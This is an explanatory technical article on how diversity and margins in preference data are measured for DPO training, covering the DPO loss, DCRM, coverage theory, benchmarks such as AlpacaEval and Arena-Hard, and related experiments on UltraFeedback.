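# Diversity in preference data: how it is measured and whether it drives alignment gains

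## Preference pairs, DPO and the meanings of diversity

Developers train a large language model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives it knowledge and fluency. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to follow instructions by training it to reproduce example answers. Most developers then add preference training, which relies on comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and one labelled rejected (worse). For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", the chosen response might explain the scattering of light correctly, while the rejected one claims that the sky reflects the sea.

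Researchers disagree about which properties of preference data make the trained model better. Many credit diversity, but they use the word to mean several different things, which causes some of the disagreement.

Preference labels can come from human annotators, judge models or reward models. Human annotators can read both responses and pick one, but their choice doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. A judge model is a language model prompted to grade answers, and it costs far less than human annotation. A reward model is trained on earlier comparisons and outputs a single number for each response. When a judge or reward model grades responses separately, the scores determine the label, so the dataset's builder also knows the external margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

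### From scores to probabilities

Nearly all preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the two scores as follows:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

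Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a probability of about 73%, and one that leads by three points about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so two excellent answers scoring 9 and 8 give the same probability as two poor answers scoring 2 and 1.

The assumptions are convenient but partly false. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods, point out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different attributes decide different comparisons. No single set of scores can reproduce these preferences.

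In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average reward, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the SFT model that this training started from.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result: the policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses) that best solves the penalised RLHF problem has the form

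$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near it, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The constant is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Bradley-Terry needs nothing except that difference. Putting it into the formula and maximising the probability of the recorded labels yields the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

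$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\beta\,\big[s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big],\qquad s_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The term $s_\theta(y)$ is how much training has changed a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. The implicit margin $m_\theta$ is how much more the log-probability has risen for the chosen response than for the rejected one. The loss falls as this margin grows, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's log-probability drops by more.

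The gradient shows what a single pair contributes to an update:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right sets the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At the first step the model equals its reference, so every implicit margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the model later ranks a pair wrongly, with a margin of −3, the weight rises to 0.95. At a margin of +3 the weight is 0.05, and at +5 it is less than 0.01. Margins of this size are easy to reach. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common default, a 10% rise in the probability of every token of a 300-token chosen response produces a margin of almost 3 if the rejected response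 is unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

The external margin does not appear in these formulas, so a pair that a judge scored 9 against 2 enters the loss in the same way as a pair scored 7 against 6, as a single label. If wide external margins help, they must help indirectly, for instance because the labels are more often right or because the texts differ in more useful ways. A pair's weight also depends on the current state of the model, so a pair that contributes a great deal at the start of training may contribute almost nothing later.

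DPO is also limited by which responses its data contains. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if that response lies outside the distribution from which the pairs come. The theorem is an idealisation, because a real network shares its parameters across all responses, so training on one also shifts the probability of similar ones. Still, the loss has no term that directly rewards an absent response, which is why coverage comes up repeatedly in this literature. Coverage means that the data contains the kinds of responses the model should learn to produce.

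### Where the responses come from

Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. The original DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model, so the data starts on-policy and gradually becomes less so as the model changes. Online DPO addresses this by generating new responses during training. Many teams instead reuse a public dataset generated by other models. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between that model and the data.

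Developers usually turn samples into preference pairs by rejection sampling. They draw several responses to one prompt, score them and keep the best, often pairing it with the worst as the rejected response. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Japanese-English models trained with DPO after SFT, without reinforcement learning. Each model has its own DPO dataset, built by drawing four responses per prompt, having a judge score them, and pairing the best with the worst where the gap in scores is large enough. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selects the rejected response by its position in the prompt's reward distribution rather than taking the lowest-scoring one.

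Most of the experiments on these questions draw their prompts from one dataset, UltraFeedback. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public collections and had four models answer each one, sampled from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, to vary the answers further. GPT-4 then scored all four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset contains 255,864 responses and 340,025 possible pairs. Researchers commonly take the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

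Cui and colleagues named scale and diversity as the key factors in making feedback data effective. A reward model trained only on their dataset, UltraFeedback, predicted human choices with 66.8% accuracy on average over four other datasets, ahead of the comparable open reward models of the time. Their main experiments support the dataset as a whole but do not separate the effect of diversity from the effects of scale and careful annotation.

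Later researchers often keep UltraFeedback's prompts but replace the responses. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated new candidate responses with 30 models from 12 families. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses 4,000 of the prompts, with five new responses to each. It excludes the prompts that UltraFeedback took from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy, because training on them would contaminate later tests on that benchmark. Sharing prompts makes studies easier to compare, but their results may depend on this particular mix of tasks.

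### What the benchmarks can show

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means the two models are rated equal. Judges favour long answers, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. Before the correction, telling the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%; afterwards the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two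 anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction adjusts for length but not for the judge's other biases, such as favouring lists. GPT-4 also labelled the UltraFeedback data, and a closely related model judges the benchmark, so part of a gain may reflect a better fit to that model family's preferences. The benchmark can also be gamed deliberately. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports an 86.5% length-controlled win rate for a constant output that ignores the instruction.

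Arena-Hard is a harder test of the same type. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 of 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, two from each of 250 topic clusters, using a model's ratings to find prompts that were specific, complex and technically demanding. A judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer twice, swapping their order the second time. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs with confidence, against 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Its prompts are mostly technical problems, in English and in a single turn, so it reveals little about casual conversation. Both benchmarks' correlations were also measured on sets of quite different models, whereas a typical DPO experiment compares several versions of one model, where the true differences are smaller and noise matters more.

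*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluates reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most domains, a reward model passes an item if it scores the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling, where the reward model picks one of several answers. The score predicted performance in reinforcement learning much less precisely. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different model lineage than the language model being trained.

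A dataset can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another, so a claim that one preference dataset is better than another needs to state the purpose. Melikidze and colleagues tested nine rules for choosing pairs, training a DPO model and a reward model on each resulting dataset. One rule, DeltaQwen, always pairs a response from a large Qwen 3 model with one from a very small Qwen 3 model. DeltaQwen gave the largest average gain on four benchmarks of the DPO model, 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the smallest gain on RewardBench 2, 0.100. Random pairs gave gains of 0.046 and 0.278, respectively. These gaps far exceed the thresholds of 0.008 and 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues set for a meaningful difference.

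### Four levels of diversity

Preference data can vary at four levels, and UltraFeedback has a separate design choice for each.

| Level | What varies | In UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Within a pair | The chosen and rejected responses, in quality, content or wording | Depends on which two of the four responses form the pair |
| Across one prompt's candidates | The set of responses from which the pair comes | Four responses from four models, each with a guiding principle |
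| Across prompts | Topics, tasks and difficulty over the whole dataset | 63,967 prompts from six collections |
| Across response sources | The models that generated the responses | A pool of 17 models |

A dataset can be diverse at one level but not at another. DeltaQwen applied to the UltraFeedback prompts covers a broad range of tasks and has a large quality gap within each pair, but its responses come from only two sources. Rejection sampling from one model uses a single source, but the candidates for a prompt can still differ widely if the developer samples with more randomness. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* deliberately fills two of its five candidate slots with responses from the same 7-billion-parameter model, sampled at two different temperatures.

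Variety in meaning is also different from variety in quality. Four excellent essays on different themes differ widely in content but have similar scores, while a correct calculation and a copy with one wrong digit have almost the same content but very different scores. Measures of dispersion, such as the Vendi score, capture differences in content, and margins capture differences in score.

Researchers seldom specify whether they mean diversity of prompts or of responses. Cui and colleagues use "diversity" for both. Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's poor RewardBench 2 result to a lack of diversity. They can only mean diversity of the responses and their sources, because all nine rules worked on identical prompts. Their result therefore provides no evidence about how many kinds of prompt a dataset needs.

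Diversity can also mean differences in annotators' values, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls heterogeneity, as distinct from distinguishability, the difference between the two responses. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) addresses one part of heterogeneity, which is that people who prefer the same response may do so with different strength. Standard DPO gives every comparison the same $\beta$, whereas MixDPO treats $\beta$ as a random quantity and learns its distribution along with the model. On PRISM, a dataset with over 1,500 annotators and many value-laden prompts, a small model's win rate over its SFT version rose from 51.1% with DPO to 59.6% with one type of distribution and 62.3% with another. On Anthropic HH, a more uniform dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the first type still raised the win rate slightly,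 but the second lowered it from 69.3% to 58.2%. MixDPO does not model disagreement over which response is better. Pairs alone may not provide enough information to do so, since Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that telling hidden types of annotator apart requires rankings of three or more responses.

### Four explanations that move together

There are four competing explanations for why some preference datasets train better models than others. The first is that a large margin between the chosen and rejected responses gives a clear and reliable signal. The second is that a pair helps to the extent that it is informative for the particular model being trained, which can be estimated from uncertainty, difficulty or influence on training. The third is that diversity across the dataset helps, since a model trained on many kinds of prompts and responses should generalise better. The fourth is that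 what matters is the absolute quality of the chosen responses, regardless of the rejected responses they are paired with.

These are hard to separate in experiments because changing one usually changes the others. Suppose a judge scores four responses to a prompt at 8, 6, 5 and 3. A pair drawn at random has, on average, a margin of 2.7 and a chosen score of 6.8. Pairing the best with the worst raises the margin to 5 and the chosen score to 8. If the trained model improves, either increase could be the cause. Pan and colleagues argue that the two usually increase together, and that wider contrast helps mainly because it tends to bring better chosen responses. Keeping the chosen response at 8 and varying the rejected one doesn't isolate the margin either, because the margin is the difference between the two scores and so changes with the quality of the rejected response.

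Selecting for variety or informativeness also changes other properties of the data. Adding models to the pool of response sources widens the range of styles and makes it more likely that some candidate is very good and another very bad. Discarding pairs with small quality margins may narrow the range of tasks by removing whole categories of prompt on which all models do about equally well. Filtering for difficult pairs tends to favour close calls, where the external margin is small and the label is more often wrong.

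## Measuring the difference between chosen and rejected responses

Researchers need to measure each property separately to distinguish between these explanations. Most start with individual pairs of responses, and the most common measure of a pair is its margin, which comes in two forms.

### External and implicit margins

The external margin is $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$, where $r$ is a scorer. It can be negative because the label may come from a person or a different scorer, and either may rank the two responses differently from $r$.

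The implicit margin is zero for every pair until DPO training begins, so describing a dataset by its implicit margins requires training a model first. To limit the computation, *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model on a small random part of the data, then computes implicit margins for the whole dataset.

In theory the two margins should agree. If a policy solves the penalised RLHF problem exactly for some reward, its implicit margins equal the differences in that reward. In practice, a short DPO run on a sample of the data stops far from that solution, and the reward model was trained on other comparisons, perhaps made by people with different preferences. Length also affects the implicit margin, which adds up changes in log-probability over all tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 100-token response gains 1 and a 500-token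 response gains 5, whatever their quality.

Deng and colleagues plotted implicit against external margins for UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation. Some pairs had large positive implicit margins but strongly negative external margins, and vice versa. By contrast, implicit margins from Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other. The implicit margin is therefore reproducible, but it could still be wrong, since two models from one family that learn from the same labels can share the same errors.

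External margins are also inconsistent with one another. Deng and colleagues took the pairs with the largest margins under one reward model and scored them with a second model of similar benchmark performance. Many of the pairs were ambiguous under the second model's scores. This is expected, because some of a noisy scorer's most extreme scores are extreme only through error. Deng and colleagues therefore combine several margins before selecting data.

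### Testing a margin with several reward models

An earlier way to check a margin was to measure its stability. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic HH pairs, each time in a different random order. They called the margin "preference strength" and computed the mean and standard deviation of each pair's ten margins.

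For about a quarter of the pairs, the mean was below zero, so the ten models on average preferred the response that the annotator had rejected, even though they had trained on that annotator's label. Many other means were close to zero. In one pair, the responses were similar questions to a user who wanted a running routine, and the mean was 0.0027. By contrast, the mean was 9.16 for a pair in which one response was a refusal to reveal a singer's home address and the other gave an address.

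Wang and colleagues then sorted a validation set by preference strength into groups of 500 pairs and had GPT-4 relabel it. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of a group with means near zero, and 16.4% of the weakest group, where the means were most negative. The mean is therefore a good predictor of whether a second judge would agree with the label. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but human labels can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

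Wang and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data, ranked by margin. On the validation set, the models trained on the two tenths with the smallest margins did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Models trained on the other six tenths learned the preferences well, but the one trained on the largest margins was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the model learning surface patterns. A pair with a very large margin can therefore be correctly labeled but too simple to learn much from.

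The standard deviation is less informative than it looks. It was lowest for pairs in the middle of the ranking and rose towards both ends. The ten models were also trained on the same data, only in different orders, so a bias in the labels would affect all of them. If annotators favoured long answers, all ten models would favour them too, and the standard deviation would stay small.

### Distances that ignore quality

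Neither margin shows how different the two texts are. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, use two distances that take no account of quality.

Token edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. "The total is 12" and "The total is 13" are one edit apart if each word and number is one token, although only one can be right. A long answer and a faithful paraphrase of it may be hundreds of edits apart.

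The log-probability difference is $|\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)|$. If the reference model gives one response a log-probability of −220 and the other −190, the difference is 30. Unlike the implicit margin, it needs no model beyond the reference model and ignores which response was chosen. The difference can be zero even for unrelated responses, if the reference model assigns them the same probability. Both distances tend to be larger for long responses.

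Huang and Goyal became interested in these distances after training worsened results in two pilot experiments. In the first, they trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs whose chosen response always came from a stronger model, Gemma-2-9B, and whose rejected response came from a weaker one, Mistral-7B. The trained model used many more emojis and more bold text, as the Gemma responses did, and its AlpacaEval win rate without length correction fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. In the second, the chosen responses were human solutions to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and the rejected ones were the model's own attempts. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began to produce repetitive text full of digits and meaningless calculations. In both cases the model learned a consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses that had little to do with quality.

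### Distance Calibrated Reward Margin

Huang and Goyal concluded that a pair teaches best when the useful differences make up a large share of all the differences. Their measure, Distance Calibrated Reward Margin (DCRM), puts the external margin in the numerator as a stand-in for the useful part and the two distances in the denominator as a stand-in for the total:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

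Here $r_\Delta$ is the external margin, $e_\Delta$ the edit distance and $p_\Delta$ the log-probability difference. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. Subtracting 0.5 gives DCRM the same sign as the margin, so a pair with a reversed label scores below zero.

Suppose one pair has a margin of 2, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 30. The numerator is 0.881 − 0.5 = 0.381, the denominator is 431, and DCRM is 0.00088. A second pair has a margin of 1, an edit distance of 100 and a log-probability difference of 10. Its numerator is 0.231, its denominator is 111, and its DCRM is 0.0021. The second pair scores more than twice as high despite its smaller margin, because its edit distance and log-probability difference are much smaller.

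The result depends on the scale of the reward model. The numerator can never exceed 0.5, and it nears that limit once the margin passes about 5. ArmoRM, the reward model in this study, gives average margins of only 0.01 to 0.04, where the numerator is nearly linear and doubling the margin roughly doubles DCRM. The reward model that Pan and colleagues use puts their best and worst UltraFeedback responses 7.6 points apart on average. At that margin the numerator is at 99.9% of its maximum, so DCRM would rank most such pairs by distance alone.

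The denominator of DCRM adds token edits to log-probabilities without rescaling either. Huang and Goyal justify this by saying that the two have similar scales in most of their settings. For responses from LLaMA-2 itself, however, the averages are 427 and 32, so edit distance makes up almost all of the denominator. Averaging DCRM over a dataset also gives great weight to pairs with very small distances between responses. For those LLaMA-2 responses, dividing the typical margin by the typical distance gives about $1.5\times10^{-5}$, a third of the reported mean DCRM.

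### What the DCRM experiments found

Huang and Goyal built three types of dataset from about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, one model generates five responses, and the ones ArmoRM scores highest and lowest form the pair. In the second, two models each generate one response, and ArmoRM decides which is better. The third uses the same pairs as the second but always labels the stronger model's response as chosen. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT on these datasets with DPO. To save money, they used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the benchmark judge.

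The results for LLaMA-2, which had a length-controlled win rate of 12.6% before training, were as follows.

| Responses and labels | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Margin | DCRM (× 10⁻⁵) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2's own, best and worst of five | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, best and worst of five | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
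| Mistral-7B, best and worst of five | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B against Mistral-7B, labels from ArmoRM | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B against Mistral-7B, Gemma always chosen | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

The win rates follow the order of DCRM exactly, but not the order of the margins. The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because the texts are identical and only some labels change. ArmoRM preferred Gemma's response in roughly 70% of the pairs, so always choosing Gemma's response reverses the labels on the other 30%. This halves the average margin, and the win rate on Arena-Hard falls from 10.6% to 6.7%.

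The other two models fit the pattern less closely. LLaMA-3.2 scored higher after training on Gemma-2-9B's responses than on its own (24.6% against 22.8%), although the DCRM of the Gemma data was less than half as high. For LLaMA-3.2 trained on pairs where Gemma's response was always chosen over Mistral's, Huang and Goyal report a win rate of 10.3% in their main results but 17.8% in their full results. The model scored 14.2% before training, so it is unclear whether this dataset helped or hurt.

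Across all the trained models, the gain in length-controlled win rate correlated at 0.43 with the dataset's average margin, −0.51 with edit distance, −0.55 with log-probability difference and 0.59 with DCRM. Gains tended to be smaller when the paired responses differed more by either distance measure, and DCRM predicted the gain slightly better than any of its parts. The gain stopped growing at the highest DCRM values, and Huang and Goyal suspect the reward model's limits are the reason.

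These correlations are modest evidence. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about 35% of the variation in gains, and there are too few trained models to distinguish 0.59 from 0.55 with confidence. To get enough data points, Huang and Goyal added eight settings in which they had selected the pairs with DCRM or with some of its components. The correlation with DCRM was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, a test with multi-turn conversations.

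The dataset types also differ in more than distance. On-policy responses have small log-probability differences for LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B, so a high DCRM may partly indicate that the data is on-policy. Choosing the best of five candidates also raises the quality of the chosen response, and the datasets with two sources had only one candidate from each source.

Re-pairing is a better test because it keeps the pool of responses fixed. For each prompt, Huang and Goyal computed DCRM for all pairs of existing candidates and kept the pair with the highest value. The table gives the length-controlled win rates before and after re-pairing.

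| Source of responses | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 22.4% → 22.4% | 22.8% → 24.8% | 27.0% → 28.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5% → 17.4% | 19.4% → 21.7% | 23.0% → 26.7% |
| Two different models | 14.1% → 16.8% | 20.0% → 24.5% | 22.4% → 26.1% |

In the first two rows, the original pairs already consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates, so re-pairing could not raise the chosen score or the margin. Yet five of the six win rates rose, by 1.1 to 3.8 points, and the sixth stayed level. Better chosen responses or a larger margin can't explain this, at least as ArmoRM measures them, so the closeness of the two responses itself seems to help.

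The third row overstates the method's benefit, because Huang and Goyal could pick from several candidates per model when re-pairing, while the original dataset had one. When they re-paired these candidates by margin alone, the win rates were 16.2%, 21.7% and 24.4%. Having more candidates accounts for most of the improvement for LLaMA-2 and about half or less for the other two.

Choosing pairs for similarity alone is not enough. When Huang and Goyal removed the margin from DCRM and picked the pairs with the most similar responses, LLaMA-2 trained on its own responses had a win rate of 14.8%, little better than before training. Removing the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0%, higher than with the full measure, but lowered the scores on the other two benchmarks. The experiments are stronger evidence for penalizing irrelevant differences than for this particular formula.

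### The distributions behind the pairs

Measuring how much the two responses in each pair differ can give a misleading picture of the whole dataset. Suppose we sample two responses from one model for every prompt and label them by tossing a coin. The responses in every pair may be hundreds of edits apart, but the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, so the labels contain no information about which response is better. To see what DPO can learn, we have to compare the distribution of chosen responses, $\pi_w(y\mid x)$, with that of rejected responses, $\pi_l(y\mid x)$.

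Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss from these two distributions. They assume that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. Their proof differentiates the loss, but there is a shorter way to see the result. Imagine two responses, $a$ and $b$, with the labels hidden. The probability that $a$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

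This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the score. DPO fits such scores with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Setting the two equal, up to a constant, gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The result holds whether or not human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also means that DPO rewards a response for being more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones, whatever the reason. If most chosen responses contain emojis and few rejected ones do, DPO rewards emojis, as in the pilot experiment with Gemma and Mistral.

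To see the role of $\beta$, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among chosen responses, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 among rejected responses. The ratios of chosen to rejected shares are therefore 2, 1 and 0.25. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 74%, B 22% and C 4%. With the common setting of $\beta=0.1$, the ratios are raised to the tenth power and A gets more than 99.9%. Actual training stops long before this extreme, so the formula describes the direction in which DPO shifts the probabilities better than it describes their final values.

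Pan and colleagues also write the result in terms of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of distributional divergence. $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log p(y)-\log q(y)$ over samples from $p$. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and infinite when $p$ produces something that $q$ never does. The optimal DPO policy is the one that minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_l)+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

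The first term pulls the policy towards the chosen responses, the second pushes it away from the rejected ones, and the third keeps it close to the reference model. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, the last two terms cancel and the optimal policy is $\pi_w$.

Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the chosen responses limits performance. They add that changing the rejected responses makes little difference if the change affects only answers that are rare among the chosen ones. The formula alone does not establish that chosen quality is the limit, because $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ have equal weight in it, so the claim rests mainly on their controlled experiments.

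Much real data violates the assumption of independence. Rejection sampling, for example, takes the best and worst responses from one batch, so the two depend on each other. The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of pairs, but in a real dataset almost every response appears only once, as either chosen or rejected, so the observed ratio is either infinite or zero. A trained network can learn from fewer pairs only because it produces similar outputs for similar texts.

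### Responses outside the data, and coverage

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves responses outside the data unchanged, assuming that training can move each response's log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ independently. If a response in the data beats its alternatives 70% of the time, its probability rises when the model's implicit margins predict 60% and falls when they predict 80%. DPO can therefore lower the probability of a good response that the model already overrates.

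This argument ignores shared parameters, and it also ignores that probabilities must sum to 1. If training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, other responses must gain. This happens in practice. When Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, trained Mistral-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Pro, a synthetic instruction dataset, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell steadily on both. Absent responses can therefore become more probable, but the loss has no way to direct that probability to the good ones among them.

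Coverage makes this concern precise. Raheja and Pochhi define it through the distribution $\mu(y\mid x)$ from which the data comes. A dataset has global coverage with constant $C$ if every policy $\pi$ and every prompt satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]\le C$$

It has partial coverage if the inequality holds for the optimal policy, even if it fails for others. If the optimal policy always gives the same answer, and that answer makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 1/0.01, so $C$ must be at least 100. If the answer never occurs in the data, no finite $C$ satisfies the inequality.

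Global coverage is a very strong condition because it must hold even for policies that always produce one fixed response $y$. For such a policy the ratio is $1/\mu(y\mid x)$, so every possible response must have a probability of at least $1/C$, and there can be at most $C$ different responses. No realistic dataset of long answers comes near this, so the condition is useful only when it is restricted to a smaller set of policies, such as those close to the reference model.

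Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem by Song and colleagues that shows why the distinction matters. To guarantee that the model reaches the optimal policy, training on a fixed set of pairs, as in standard DPO, needs global coverage, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. Online training samples answers from the model's own policy, so it can correct the model when it overrates a bad answer. Training on a fixed dataset leaves that mistake uncorrected if the answer is outside the data.

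Coverage differs from diversity across the dataset. If the data came from the optimal policy, the ratio would be 1 everywhere and partial coverage would be perfect, even if that policy gave nearly the same answer every time. A dataset of varied but mediocre answers can have high dispersion and still lack the answers the model should learn.

### The ideal rejected response

Researchers disagree about whether the rejected response should be much worse than the chosen one or almost as good. Won and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends on where the model starts and where it should end up. They describe the change from a reference policy to another policy by the differential information distribution

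$$q_{\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The idea is Bayesian. The reference policy is a prior belief about what to write, the new policy is the belief after learning some fact about good responses, and $q$ describes responses by that fact alone. If the update makes safe answers more probable and changes nothing else, $q$ is concentrated on safe answers. The definition requires both policies to give every possible response some probability.

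Now let $\pi^*$ be the policy that the developer wants, and suppose the chosen responses come from the reference model. This is roughly true when the developer has first fine-tuned that model on them. Won and colleagues prove that DPO then arrives at $\pi^*$ if the rejected responses come from

$$\pi_l(y)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

Setting $\pi_w=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{DPO}}=\pi^*$ in Pan and colleagues' result and solving for $\pi_l$ gives the same formula. The rejected responses should contain more of whatever the model should produce less often.

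The reference probabilities of responses A, B and C are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target probabilities are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. With $\beta=1$, the ideal shares among rejected responses are 24% for A, 24% for B and 53% for C. With $\beta=0.1$, they are 47%, 30% and 23%, which is close to the reference probabilities. A small $\beta$ magnifies every difference between chosen and rejected responses, so a slight imbalance is enough to reach the target, and always rejecting the worst candidate would push the model well past it.

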